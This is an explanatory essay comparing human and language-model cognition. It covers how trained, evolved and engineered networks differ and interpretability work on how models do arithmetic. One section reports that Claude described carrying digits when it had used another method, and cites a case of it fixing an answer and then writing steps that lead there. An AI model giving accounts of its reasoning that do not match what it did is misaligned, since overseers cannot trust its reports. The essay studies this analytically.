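Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that similar outputs conceal very different processes. They divide human judgment into seven stages and contrast each with what a language model does. For example, they say that people start from perception and social life, while a model starts from text, and that unlike people, a model has no goals and nothing to lose. They also claim that people reason about causes and notice their own uncertainty, while models only follow statistical patterns in language.

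Some of these contrasts are hard to dispute, since a language model hasn't had a childhood. The claims about causes and uncertainty need more support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe text generation as a random walk in which the model repeatedly picks the next token according to its probability. That correctly describes how tokens are picked, but not how the model computes their probabilities. The computation could in principle include a causal model or an estimate of the model's own reliability.

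Gilestro thinks arguments of this kind often fall into a "mimicry trap", in which critics concede that a performance is good but define real intelligence so that the performer can't qualify. His example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved poet in Boston. In 1772 eighteen prominent men examined her because printers didn't believe an African woman could have written her poems. They vouched for her, but Thomas Jefferson later dismissed her work. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the reasoning, not the moral stakes.

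Gilestro's modern examples include an earlier paper that Quattrociocchi co-wrote, in which six language models and a group of people judged the reliability of news sources. According to Gilestro, the models agreed with expert ratings on 85 to 97 percent of the unreliable sources, while the people did about as well as chance. Yet the paper described the models' success as a simulation of judgment and the people's failure as the use of different indicators.

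Gilestro is right that a criterion isn't empirical if no output could ever satisfy it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues partly avoid this objection by proposing to test whether a model asks for missing information, declines to answer when it should, and keeps to the right conclusion when a familiar correlation no longer holds. These are all tests of output, chosen because different processes should produce different results. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a linguistic construction, and that the underlying problem persists even when its answers are accurate and well calibrated. It is hard to see what result on their tests would change their minds.

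Gilestro goes too far, however, when he objects that nobody asks people to prove they succeeded for the right reasons. With people, we start from a high probability that they work roughly as we do. As Millière and Rathkopf note, psychological experiments on people rely on many background assumptions about how people typically operate, and we can't take those for granted with a language model. The same answer can therefore justify confidence about a person's process and leave us unsure about a machine's. (Wheatley's doubters had no such excuse, since she was a person.)

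The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Gilestro defines intelligence as flexible success in new situations, and he credits octopuses with it, though their nervous systems are very unlike ours. If he is right, models could be good judges of news sources without judging them as people do. The process would still matter for predicting how a model will perform on new sources. A model that had learned only the reputations of well-known outlets might agree with the experts about all of them and be useless on a site that opened last week. Gilestro's answer is to test the model on new cases, which is sensible but covers only the cases someone has thought of.

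### What we know about people

All these comparisons assume that we know how people do things, and much of that knowledge also comes from behavior. Sternberg used the time people took to answer to infer how they search their memories. Griffiths and colleagues discuss a larger example, the theory that human thought manipulates symbols according to rules. Some of the strongest evidence for it was that people combine familiar ideas in new ways, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn from few examples.

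Neural networks now do similar things. About 67 percent of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Such behavior was good evidence for symbolic processing in people when nothing else seemed able to produce it. Now that networks without built-in symbolic rules produce it too, it no longer distinguishes well between the two explanations of the human mind. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that supporting the symbolic theory as an account of the steps people take will require new evidence. They don't conclude that the theory is false, since networks might have learned to carry out symbolic procedures themselves.

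One recommendation is to compare people and models on accuracy, errors, response times, uncertainty and what they can put into words, using tasks unlike those in the models' training data. Researchers can also alter the activity inside a network and see how its answers change, which is rarely practical with a person.

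## Engineered, evolved and trained systems

The worked example with Bayes's rule used an illustrative starting probability of 0.20 that a new system adds the way a schoolchild does. A serious starting estimate can't come from the output it is supposed to help interpret, so the obvious alternative is to base it on how the system came about. Engineering, natural selection and gradient descent (the weight-adjusting procedure that trains neural networks) can all produce something that does a job well, but they differ in what they select, what they leave undetermined and whether anyone understands the result.

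### Three routes to a working system

Absolute value, written |*x*|, is a function simple enough to build by hand. It leaves positive numbers alone and removes the minus sign from negative ones, so its graph is a V. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, construct it from two units of a neural network:

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)

One unit passes positive inputs through, the other passes negative inputs through with the sign flipped, and the network adds their outputs. An engineer works this way, picking parts whose behavior she already knows and joining them so that the whole meets a specification. She usually also decides whatever the specification leaves open. The parts may still interact in ways that surprise her, but she can explain why the network works, and she knows without trying it that it will handle a million as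 well as it handles 1.

Natural selection works without a specification. Organisms differ, some leave more offspring, and the offspring inherit many of the differences. Over generations, this preserves variants that helped organisms reproduce, along with some that did no harm. Selection can preserve any kind of mechanism that meets certain constraints. An animal has to grow from a single cell, feed all its parts, and descend from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived to reproduce, whereas an engineer can take a machine apart and start again. The online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes this point about neurons, which have to function as living cells as well as fire. Nobody designed neurons, so biologists have had to work out how they function.

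Gradient descent shifts the weights in whatever direction reduces the error on the training data, whereas mutations occur without regard to whether they help. It selects for low error, which doesn't determine the network's internal organization or its outputs for inputs unlike the training data. When Lehman and Stanley trained networks on points from |*x*|, most of them matched the V within the training range but didn't continue it systematically outside that range. Points between −1 and 1 fit a repeating zigzag just as well as a V, so the data didn't determine how the pattern should continue. Developers have to work out a network's method after training, as biologists do with evolved organisms.

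A person's ability to do sums comes from evolution, training and engineering. Natural selection shaped the brain, experience changed it, and a teacher showed the person how to carry, a procedure that people devised and can justify. Language models have a much less mixed history. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes them as the first highly sophisticated systems to arise without anything like the perceptual, developmental or evolutionary processes that supposedly produced representations in animals. This difference is a reason to start with a lower probability that humans and language models share a process. How much lower depends on whether they face similar constraints.

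### What constrains a brain and a language model

Several constraints clearly differ:

- The amount of language. The estimates that Griffiths and colleagues cite imply that a model trains on more than ten thousand times as much language as a person learns from, so it can afford methods that need a great many examples.
- Energy. A brain runs on what its owner eats, which presumably favored methods that save energy. Developers pay for electricity, but the usual training objective doesn't charge the model for it. A network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for an easy token as for a hard one.
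- Steps in sequence. If a neuron needs about a millisecond to reset, a person who answers within a second has time for at most a thousand or so firings one after another, though vast numbers of neurons can fire side by side. A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to spread them over several tokens, which is one reason why writing out intermediate steps helps.
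- Memory. A model can consult the exact wording of everything that still fits in its input, but its weights normally stay the same throughout a conversation. People lose the exact wording within seconds and may remember the gist for years.
- Tokens. A model doesn't receive letters or sounds. The number 36 may arrive as one token, in which case nothing in the input shows that it ends in a 6, and the model has to learn this from other text.

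These differences might explain why Claude doesn't carry when it adds. Working column by column suits someone with paper who can keep only a few digits in mind. A model receives both numbers at once, possibly as single tokens, and has a limited number of steps before it must answer, so estimating the total and finding the last digit in parallel is a better fit. However, this explanation was made after the fact. The same constraints are also compatible with a memorized table, so nobody could have predicted the actual method from them.

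### Why hard tasks might lead to the same solution

Systems developed under different constraints can still use the same mechanism, because the task itself limits which mechanisms work. The eye is the usual biological example. The last common ancestor of vertebrates and octopuses had at most a simple light-sensing organ, yet both lineages evolved a camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. The number of ways to form a sharp image is limited, and lenses work the same way in any animal.

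The wiring behind the lens is another matter. In vertebrates the nerve fibers run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in the retina, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses the fibers leave from behind, so there is no gap. Both arrangements allow good eyesight, so the task didn't force a choice between them and the difference probably goes back to how each lineage first built its retina. (Insects, with their compound eyes, show that even the camera design isn't the only option.)

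Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 that the same logic applies to networks and brains. According to their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, and the more alike any two solutions will probably be. Their argument was informal, but Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a version of it in *Contravariance Theory* for pairs of networks with similar layered structures.

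Yamins and Nayebi distinguish two ways in which a layer of network A can resemble a layer of network B. In *weak alignment*, each unit's activity in B is a weighted sum of the activities in A, plus a constant. In *strong alignment*, every unit in A has its own counterpart in B, whose activity is the same except for scale. Strong alignment comes close to what Buller required for process equivalence, a counterpart for each intermediate state. Yamins and Nayebi show that for hard tasks, weak alignment leads to strong alignment, even though strong alignment seems much harder to achieve. A common type of unit outputs zero up to some threshold and rises from there, so a graph of its output has a kink. Weighted sums can stretch or tilt a kink but can't smooth it away. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after such units act, the kinks that matter to the task have to line up, and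 so do the units that produce them.

The theorem also gives a minimum for how many units line up. Let *d* be the number of units in a layer of A, and *m* the smallest number of units that any network of that design could use in that layer and still do the task as well. If A and B are weakly aligned at that layer and the next, then

share of A's units with a counterpart in B ≥ *m* / *d*

If a task needs at least 90 units, then at least 90 percent of the units in a layer of 100 have counterparts, but only 9 percent are guaranteed to have them in a layer of 1,000. Further theorems show that when two networks have no more units than they need and are weakly aligned at the last layer, their earlier layers are also aligned.

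The theorems don't establish Yamins and Nayebi's conclusion that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable. They apply to networks with particular kinds of units and little spare capacity, and nobody has shown that either a brain or a large language model meets these conditions. The two systems would also have to be solving the same task, and predicting the next token may not be what a person's brain does when it processes language. Finding out whether networks and brains represent things alike requires measurement.

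### Spare capacity and shortcuts

The same formula supports an argument for divergence. A network with many more units than it needs can do the task in many ways, and the training objective doesn't favor the way people do it.

A task can also be easier than it looks. If the cows in a set of photographs nearly always stand on grass and the camels on sand, a network can label nearly every photograph correctly by checking the color of the ground. A cue that gives right answers on the training data but isn't what people take the task to be about is called a *shortcut*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) was the first full statement of the idea. According to the summary of the research in *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022), networks tend to learn easy features, such as backgrounds or textures, when these are enough to label the training images correctly.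 Researchers have also produced the effect on purpose by adding specially computed noise to training images. Networks trained on those images did terribly on test images, apparently because they had learned the noise.

Shortcuts weaken the argument from hard tasks, because a network is limited by the difficulty of its training data, which can be much lower than the difficulty of the intended task. Shortcuts eventually cause errors, such as when a network that relies on grass to recognize cows is given a photo of a cow on a beach. But with spare capacity, two networks can produce the same output for every input and still work quite differently inside.

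### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examines such a case. One of the networks it studies came from Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures. A small network generated each picture by converting each pixel's coordinates and distance from the center into a color. The site showed a user 15 pictures, and the user chose one or more as parents. A program called NEAT then made the next generation by altering the parents' weights, sometimes adding units or links, and combining networks if the user had chosen several. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from. They had no set goal, and one line of descent eventually led to a convincing picture of a skull.

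Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, for 100,000 steps of gradient descent to reproduce the skull's 65,536 pixels. The two skulls look identical. Because each picture shows the color its network gives for every position, a reader can see the input-output equivalence by comparing the pictures.

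Each internal unit also has an activity level at every pixel, so its activity can be drawn as a picture too. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. This network has only 24 distinct patterns, some of which correspond to the overall shape of the skull, the eyes, the nose or the mouth. The trained network's patterns are irregular, and left-right symmetry doesn't seem to appear until the output.

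The researchers then altered one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one change opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink, while in the trained network such changes only distorted the picture. A butterfly and an apple showed the same contrast. One weight in the evolved apple swung the stem around the top of the fruit, while in the trained version a weight that changed the apple's size also changed its stem. The researchers chose the paper's examples to show both kinds of network at their best, and published all the others.

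Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organization a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network encodes a single regularity, such as symmetry, in several separate places, and entangled because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. The absolute value network can illustrate fracture. Compare

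*k* × [max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*)]  and  *a* × max(0, *x*) + *b* × max(0, −*x*)

When *k*, *a* and *b* all equal 1, the two formulas give the same result for every number. Changing *k* to 2 makes the V steeper but keeps it symmetrical. Changing *a* to 2 moves only one arm.

The trained network might be just as orderly as the evolved one, but with its patterns spread over many units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues recombined the units' activity along the directions in which it varied most, and the patterns looked only slightly more organized. They also altered many weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks made only of the more standard kinked units were disorganized too. These results seem to be good evidence that the difference is real, although the main comparison relies on people judging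 how orderly pictures look.

### What caused the difference

The two networks differed in more than whether evolution or gradient descent produced them. In Picbreeder, people selected pictures according to their taste. People tend to like symmetry, and it appeared in the skull's ancestry between steps 20 and 36, long before anything like a skull, so later pictures inherited it. Kumar and colleagues also describe a 2011 experiment in which NEAT evolved networks towards a fixed target picture without people choosing. These networks had more units and links than the Picbreeder originals, which hints that aiming directly at a target may matter more than the choice of algorithm. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) rebuilds Picbreeder with AI models making the choices, but it aims to reproduce the conditions of the original, not necessarily the quality of the networks' internal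 structure.

The networks also differed in their wiring. Gradient descent failed in all three attempts to draw the skull on the evolved network's original sparse wiring, so the comparison uses a layered version with many more links for training to use. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, found that wiring matters. When they kept the evolved wiring pattern and trained its weights from scratch, with suitable settings, they got partly organized and often symmetrical patterns. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and made it more orderly. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not achieve this, and neither did using too many or too few layers.

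Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They added a second network that compresses the first one's internal activity, and penalized the first when its activity was hard to compress. The butterfly network then developed a more symmetrical internal structure, though not on every run, and it drew the butterfly's body slightly worse. Gradient descent can therefore produce fairly orderly networks, but an objective that rewards only the right picture does little to favor them.

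### Does it matter if the picture is right?

The difference between the evolved and trained networks may not matter to someone who only wants a picture of a skull, but it starts to matter when the network has to learn something else. Lehman and Stanley retrained skull networks on only the area around the mouth, moving towards an open mouth and back for 30 rounds, and measured the damage to the rest of the face. The face stayed intact in the evolved network but gradually decayed in the trained one. Nobody could have predicted this from the pictures, because the two networks had the same outputs before retraining.

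The advantage disappeared when the change didn't fit the evolved network's organization. Both networks deteriorated badly after retraining on a skull with an X painted over one side. The open mouth in the mouth test came from varying a weight in the evolved network, which could have favored that network. Lehman and Stanley therefore tested two targets made by an image-editing model, a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network still forgot less, though not every edit they tried worked equally well.

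They also added spare units to the evolved networks, connected so weakly at first that the pictures didn't change. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot. This supports the argument from spare capacity more directly than the original comparison, because the networks started with the same evolved organization and differed only in how many spare units they had.

### Beyond small image networks

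Nobody can show a language model's whole behavior in a picture, so Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in its outputs. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but every time it was asked to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9. In 2025, the image generator in GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed when asked to do the same for an ape's hand. The researchers take these results to mean that the models had separate procedures where one would have been enough.

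This is much weaker evidence than the skulls, because any output is a poor guide to process. There were only a few trials, and a single counting procedure could also give the wrong total if an earlier step got the number of geese wrong. GPT-4 adds up the animals correctly. Kumar and colleagues admit that this could mean its procedures have merged, or that they are still separate and more training data has filled the gaps between them.

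The skull result doesn't refute the contravariance principle either. Drawing one skull is an easy task by Yamins and Nayebi's standard, since the evolved network needed only 24 patterns, so a larger network could do it in many other ways. Predicting human text is far more demanding, but language models also have vastly more units, and it is unclear which matters more. Sheppard and colleagues tried their compression penalty on a small network of the type used for language models as it learned a form of division with remainders. With the most effective version of the penalty, the network needed about a twelfth as many training steps before it could solve problems it hadn't seen. This suggests that a more regular internal structure helps with new cases, though the task had only 9,312 possible problems.

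A network that has to draw only one skull gains little from representing symmetry, because it can learn each half separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and imagine continuing to trillions. At some point, learning that skulls are symmetrical might become easier than learning every half separately, or the network might keep adding separately learned halves.

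## Algorithms found inside trained networks

Interpretability is the study of what a trained network computes internally. Researchers use it to investigate questions such as how Claude adds, which they can't answer from its outputs or design alone. Every weight in a network, and the activity of every unit, is a number that a computer can record or change. Some of the clearest results concern arithmetic, because the right answers are undisputed and the methods a network might use are fairly easy to write down.

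### From correlation to cause

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activity. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave problems such as "226 − 68 =" to Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta, and trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the problem. The probes could read the answer accurately only at the equals sign, and only from about halfway through the model's layers.

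A successful probe shows that a model contains certain information, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a car's speedometer shows its speed, but moving the needle won't make the car go faster. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the pattern that encodes it and see what happens to the output.

*Activation patching* copies activity from one run of the model into another. Nikankin and colleagues recorded the activity of each part of the model on "21 + 17 =", then ran the model on "226 − 68 =" and replaced one part's activity with the recording. If this made 158 less probable, or 38 more probable, that part mattered to the calculation. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting its activity to zero or to its average over many problems.

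These tests are most informative when a hypothesis predicts the new output. If a pattern represents the 36 in 36 + 59, replacing it with the pattern for 37 should produce 96. Researchers can also write a formula for the pattern, replace the pattern with the formula's result, and check whether the model still works. If it does, the formula probably captures what the model was using.

### Addition on a clock face

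Modular addition works like a clock, where 10 + 3 makes 1 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the design that language models also use, to add on a clock with 113 hours. It had one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a layer of 512 ordinary units.

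Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible problems. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the rest climbed to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. By then the network had evidently learned a general method.

The method starts by turning each number *a* on a clock with *p* hours into the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, where 2π is a full turn and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. With *k* = 1 the numbers go around in the usual order, and with *k* = 5 each number sits five hours further around than the one before. The network stores the cosine and sine of the angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle.

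It then adds the two angles, using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is approximately a weighted sum, over a few frequencies, of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. For the right answer this happens at every frequency, so the right answer gets the highest score. The trained network used the five frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

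We can do 10 + 3 this way by hand on an ordinary clock. With *k* = 1, 10 becomes 300° and 3 becomes 90°. The cosine and sine of 300° are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 90° are 0 and 1. The identities give

cosine of the total = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the total = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the cosine and sine of 30°, which is where the 1 is. But one frequency doesn't separate the right answer very well from its neighbors, so a second one helps:

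| Candidate answer | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 or 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 or 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 or 9 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 6 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With only the first frequency, the right answer leads by 0.13. With both, it leads by 1.

The formula accounts for 95 percent of the variation in the real network's scores, but that is still a correlation, so Nanda and colleagues altered the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its scores made its error much larger. Removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70 percent, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 units with simple trigonometric formulas, and the network's accuracy didn't change. These results would be hard to explain if the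 network were doing something else, though researchers have since argued about how it combines the two numbers.

Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorized answers. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric method. It then lost the memorized answers, apparently because the training procedure penalized large weights. Its answers to the training problems stayed correct while the process that produced them changed almost completely.

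### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the clock and reported that very similar networks could learn a different method, which they called the pizza. Both methods first place the two numbers on a circle. The clock adds their angles, so its result is another point on the circle. The pizza takes the point halfway between them, which usually lies inside the circle.

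The midpoint of 12 and 1 on an ordinary clock is near the rim, in the direction of half past twelve. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the same direction but much closer to the center, and the midpoint of 5 and 8 is on the opposite side, towards half past six. On a clock, all three pairs add up to 1, and their midpoints are on one straight line through the center. Every sum has its own line, so a network can find the sum by determining which line the midpoint is on. The lines cut the circle into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

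Unlike the clock, the pizza can't distinguish the sums of pairs of numbers that are opposite each other on the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the center. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8 percent of problems right. With three circles it got 91.4 percent, and the complete network got all of them right, as the clock networks did.

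In the pizza, each frequency's score has an extra factor:

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

With *k* = 1 on an ordinary clock, the factor is 0.97 for 12 + 1 and 0.26 for 10 + 3. A single-circle pizza would therefore give the right answer a much larger lead over the others for 12 + 1 than for 10 + 3, while a clock would give it the same lead for both. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75 percent for the clock formula. The scores provided some evidence about the process, even though the final answers were the same.

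A network's design seems to influence which method it learns. The clock method multiplies cosines and sines, which attention can do. The pizza method only needs absolute values, which a pair of ordinary units can compute, as in the V-shaped function in the previous section. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting from 0, where the attention was fixed, to 1, where the network could learn it. As the setting increased, the learned method changed fairly sharply from the pizza to the clock. In wider networks, this change happened at a higher setting.

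### One method or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the clock and the pizza are versions of the same abstract method. They call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after an old result about finding a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits the number to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second limits it to 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number below 91 on both lists.

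The networks do something similar, using clues that favor some answers without ruling out the others. In the table above, both frequencies give 1 the highest score. The first scores 2 and 12 nearly as high, and the second scores 6 and 8 nearly as high, so only 1 scores high on both. This description applies whether a network computes the scores with a clock or a pizza, just as two programs can run the same search while storing their data differently.

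This description is abstract, but it does rule out some mechanisms, such as a memorized table. McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies a network needs for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours, and their trained networks fitted that pattern. On a clock with 66 hours, a number that has exact divisors, the networks tended to use frequencies that gave exact clues.

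Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. They compared hundreds of trained networks and examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published, one a supposed clock and the other a pizza. In both, the inputs to the units after the attention layer formed the disc of midpoints that a pizza should have, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 percent of the variation. If they are right, the standard example of two mechanisms producing the same output mostly involves only one mechanism. Still, the two published networks differed clearly in how their scores depended on the distance between the numbers, so they can't have been identical in every respect.

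If we set that dispute aside and use Zhong and colleagues' descriptions, the clock method puts 12 + 1 and 10 + 3 in the same state after combining the inputs, but the pizza method puts them in different states. The states don't match one to one, so the two methods aren't equivalent by Buller's standard. They are equivalent if we describe the process only as collecting several periodic clues and adding up the scores.

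Which description is better depends on the purpose. The abstract one explains why networks with different designs learn similar frequencies. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires the more detailed one, because only the pizza algorithm is especially unreliable when adding numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

*Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network, trained to do these sums with pictures instead of tokens, also learned periodic features and used trigonometric identities to combine them. But by Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only about a third of their successful one-layer transformers, and no more than 12 percent of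 the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. They left most of the other arrangements, which included lines and more complicated curves, for later study.

### Addition in language models

Circular representations of numbers also appear in networks trained on ordinary text, where they are less expected than in a network trained only on modular addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how three language models add numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B got 80.5, 77.2 and 98 percent of the sums right, respectively. All three represent numbers as a helix, which combines a line for the size of the number with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 represents the last digit, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position on it.

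This gives a way to add 36 and 59 without carrying. On the circle of 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is the same as 180°, the position of every number ending in 5, so the last digit of the sum is 5. The line and the circle of 100 can give the rest of the answer.

To test whether the models used the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with one of the numbers changed, then patched in activity for the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. Copying the model's real activity at the best layer raised that score by 8.34. Patching in a helix fitted to the activity raised it by 7.21, even though the helix is described by nine quantities and the activity by 4,096. A polynomial fitted with nine quantities raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order didn't work, so the formula's flexibility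 alone doesn't explain the result.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the helices through GPT-J. Attention in the middle layers copies the two helices to the end of the problem, the next few layers build a helix for the sum, and the last layers turn it into an answer. They call this the clock algorithm. However, they couldn't isolate the step where the model combines the two helices, which is where the clock algorithm would differ from the pizza algorithm. They also think the clock may be only one of several methods these models use. Gemma-2-9B, which receives each digit as a separate token, must do something extra to put the digits together.

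Nikankin and colleagues studied two of the same models, along with Llama3-8B and its larger version, and concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent algorithm. The bag is a large collection of units that each respond to a simple pattern and make certain answers a little more probable. For "226 − 68 =", one unit responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. No single unit identifies 158, but the small increases add up to give it the highest score.

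About 200 units (1.5 percent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for accurate answers. Nikankin and colleagues automatically sorted the most important units and matched 91 percent of them to at least one type of heuristic. A unit counted as a match if the problems that activated it overlapped by at least 60 percent with the problems the heuristic covered. Nearly half of the important units for each operation were specific to that operation, so the models don't seem to have one general procedure for arithmetic.

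The two accounts differ more in what they call the mechanism than in what they find in the models. A unit that responds to results between 150 and 180 picks out a stretch of a number line, and a unit that responds to a particular last digit picks out a point on a circle. With enough units of both kinds, a bag of heuristics starts to approximate addition on a helix. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but regard them as part of something more complicated.

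The choice of words still affects what we should expect on new problems. Calling the process an algorithm suggests that it will work for any numbers, while a collection of heuristics may have gaps. The evidence fits heuristics better, since all three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models were less accurate on larger numbers, even though no number was above 99.

This method resembles a child's column addition mainly at an abstract level. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that decimal digits are periodic, since the last digit repeats every 10 and the last two every 100. They suspect that models use circles for the same reason people use digits, which is that reading a total off a single line would be less accurate. The child and the model both break a number into parts they can handle exactly, but they recombine the parts differently.

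The two pathways that Anthropic found in Claude, one estimating the total and the other determining the last digit, fit this picture well. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports the research, which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small version of Claude. As *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* explains, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues devised the method, which compares the original model with a replacement model built to be easier to examine. A pathway found in the replacement is therefore a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests it by altering Claude itself.

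### What a model reports about its method

Claude described carrying the 1, but it had used a different method. A person who learned to carry at school can usually describe the method correctly, partly because they learned it by following a teacher's description. If Anthropic is right about how Claude learned to explain sums, nothing in Claude's training made its explanations match its method.

Steps that a model writes out before it answers become part of its input, so they can affect the answer, unlike an explanation requested afterwards. If Claude added two long numbers column by column in writing and used each written carry in the next column, it would actually be carrying. The same model could then have one method for sums it does at once and another for sums it works through in writing.

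But steps that come before an answer didn't necessarily produce it. A reader commenting on Anthropic's account pointed to an example in which Claude settled on the number a calculation should reach and then worked out steps that would lead there. To the reader, this looked like a special case of planning ahead, in which Claude would choose the answer before the steps that precede it in the written argument.

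A model's written steps can be tested in the same way as its internal activity, by changing a step, such as altering a carry from 1 to 2, and checking whether the answer changes to match. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on that step, or it corrected the mistake. A stated method is a useful hypothesis and may be true for some tasks, but it needs to be tested this way before anyone uses it to predict what the model will do next.

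### Planning and other human-like steps

The same research on Claude 3.5 Haiku also found processes that look more like a person's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the model plans rhyming verse in a way many people who write it would recognize. Before it starts a line, it identifies words that could rhyme at the end, and these candidates influence how it builds the whole line.

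A language model produces one token at a time, but training it to predict the next token can reward planning further ahead. In a poem, the next word often depends on the rhyme that the poet is working towards, so a model that has already picked out possible rhymes can better predict the words leading up to them.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that when the model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it represents Texas as an intermediate step instead of using a memorized link from Dallas to Austin. They were able to manipulate that step. A person who had to work out the answer would probably go through Texas too. In another experiment, the model used both language-specific circuits and circuits shared between languages, and the shared ones were more prominent than in a smaller, less capable model. This is some evidence that better models rely more on general concepts,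 though comparing two models can't establish a trend.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a broader resemblance in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started from a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. According to this theory, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, in specialized systems. A small amount of information enters a global workspace, which makes it available to many systems at once, and people can report and reason about only this information.

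Gurnee and colleagues developed the Jacobian lens, a technique for finding the internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words. (A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly.) They call these patterns the J-space. The model can report what is in it, hold something there when asked, and use it for the unspoken steps of a problem. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once the pattern for France is active in Claude's J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

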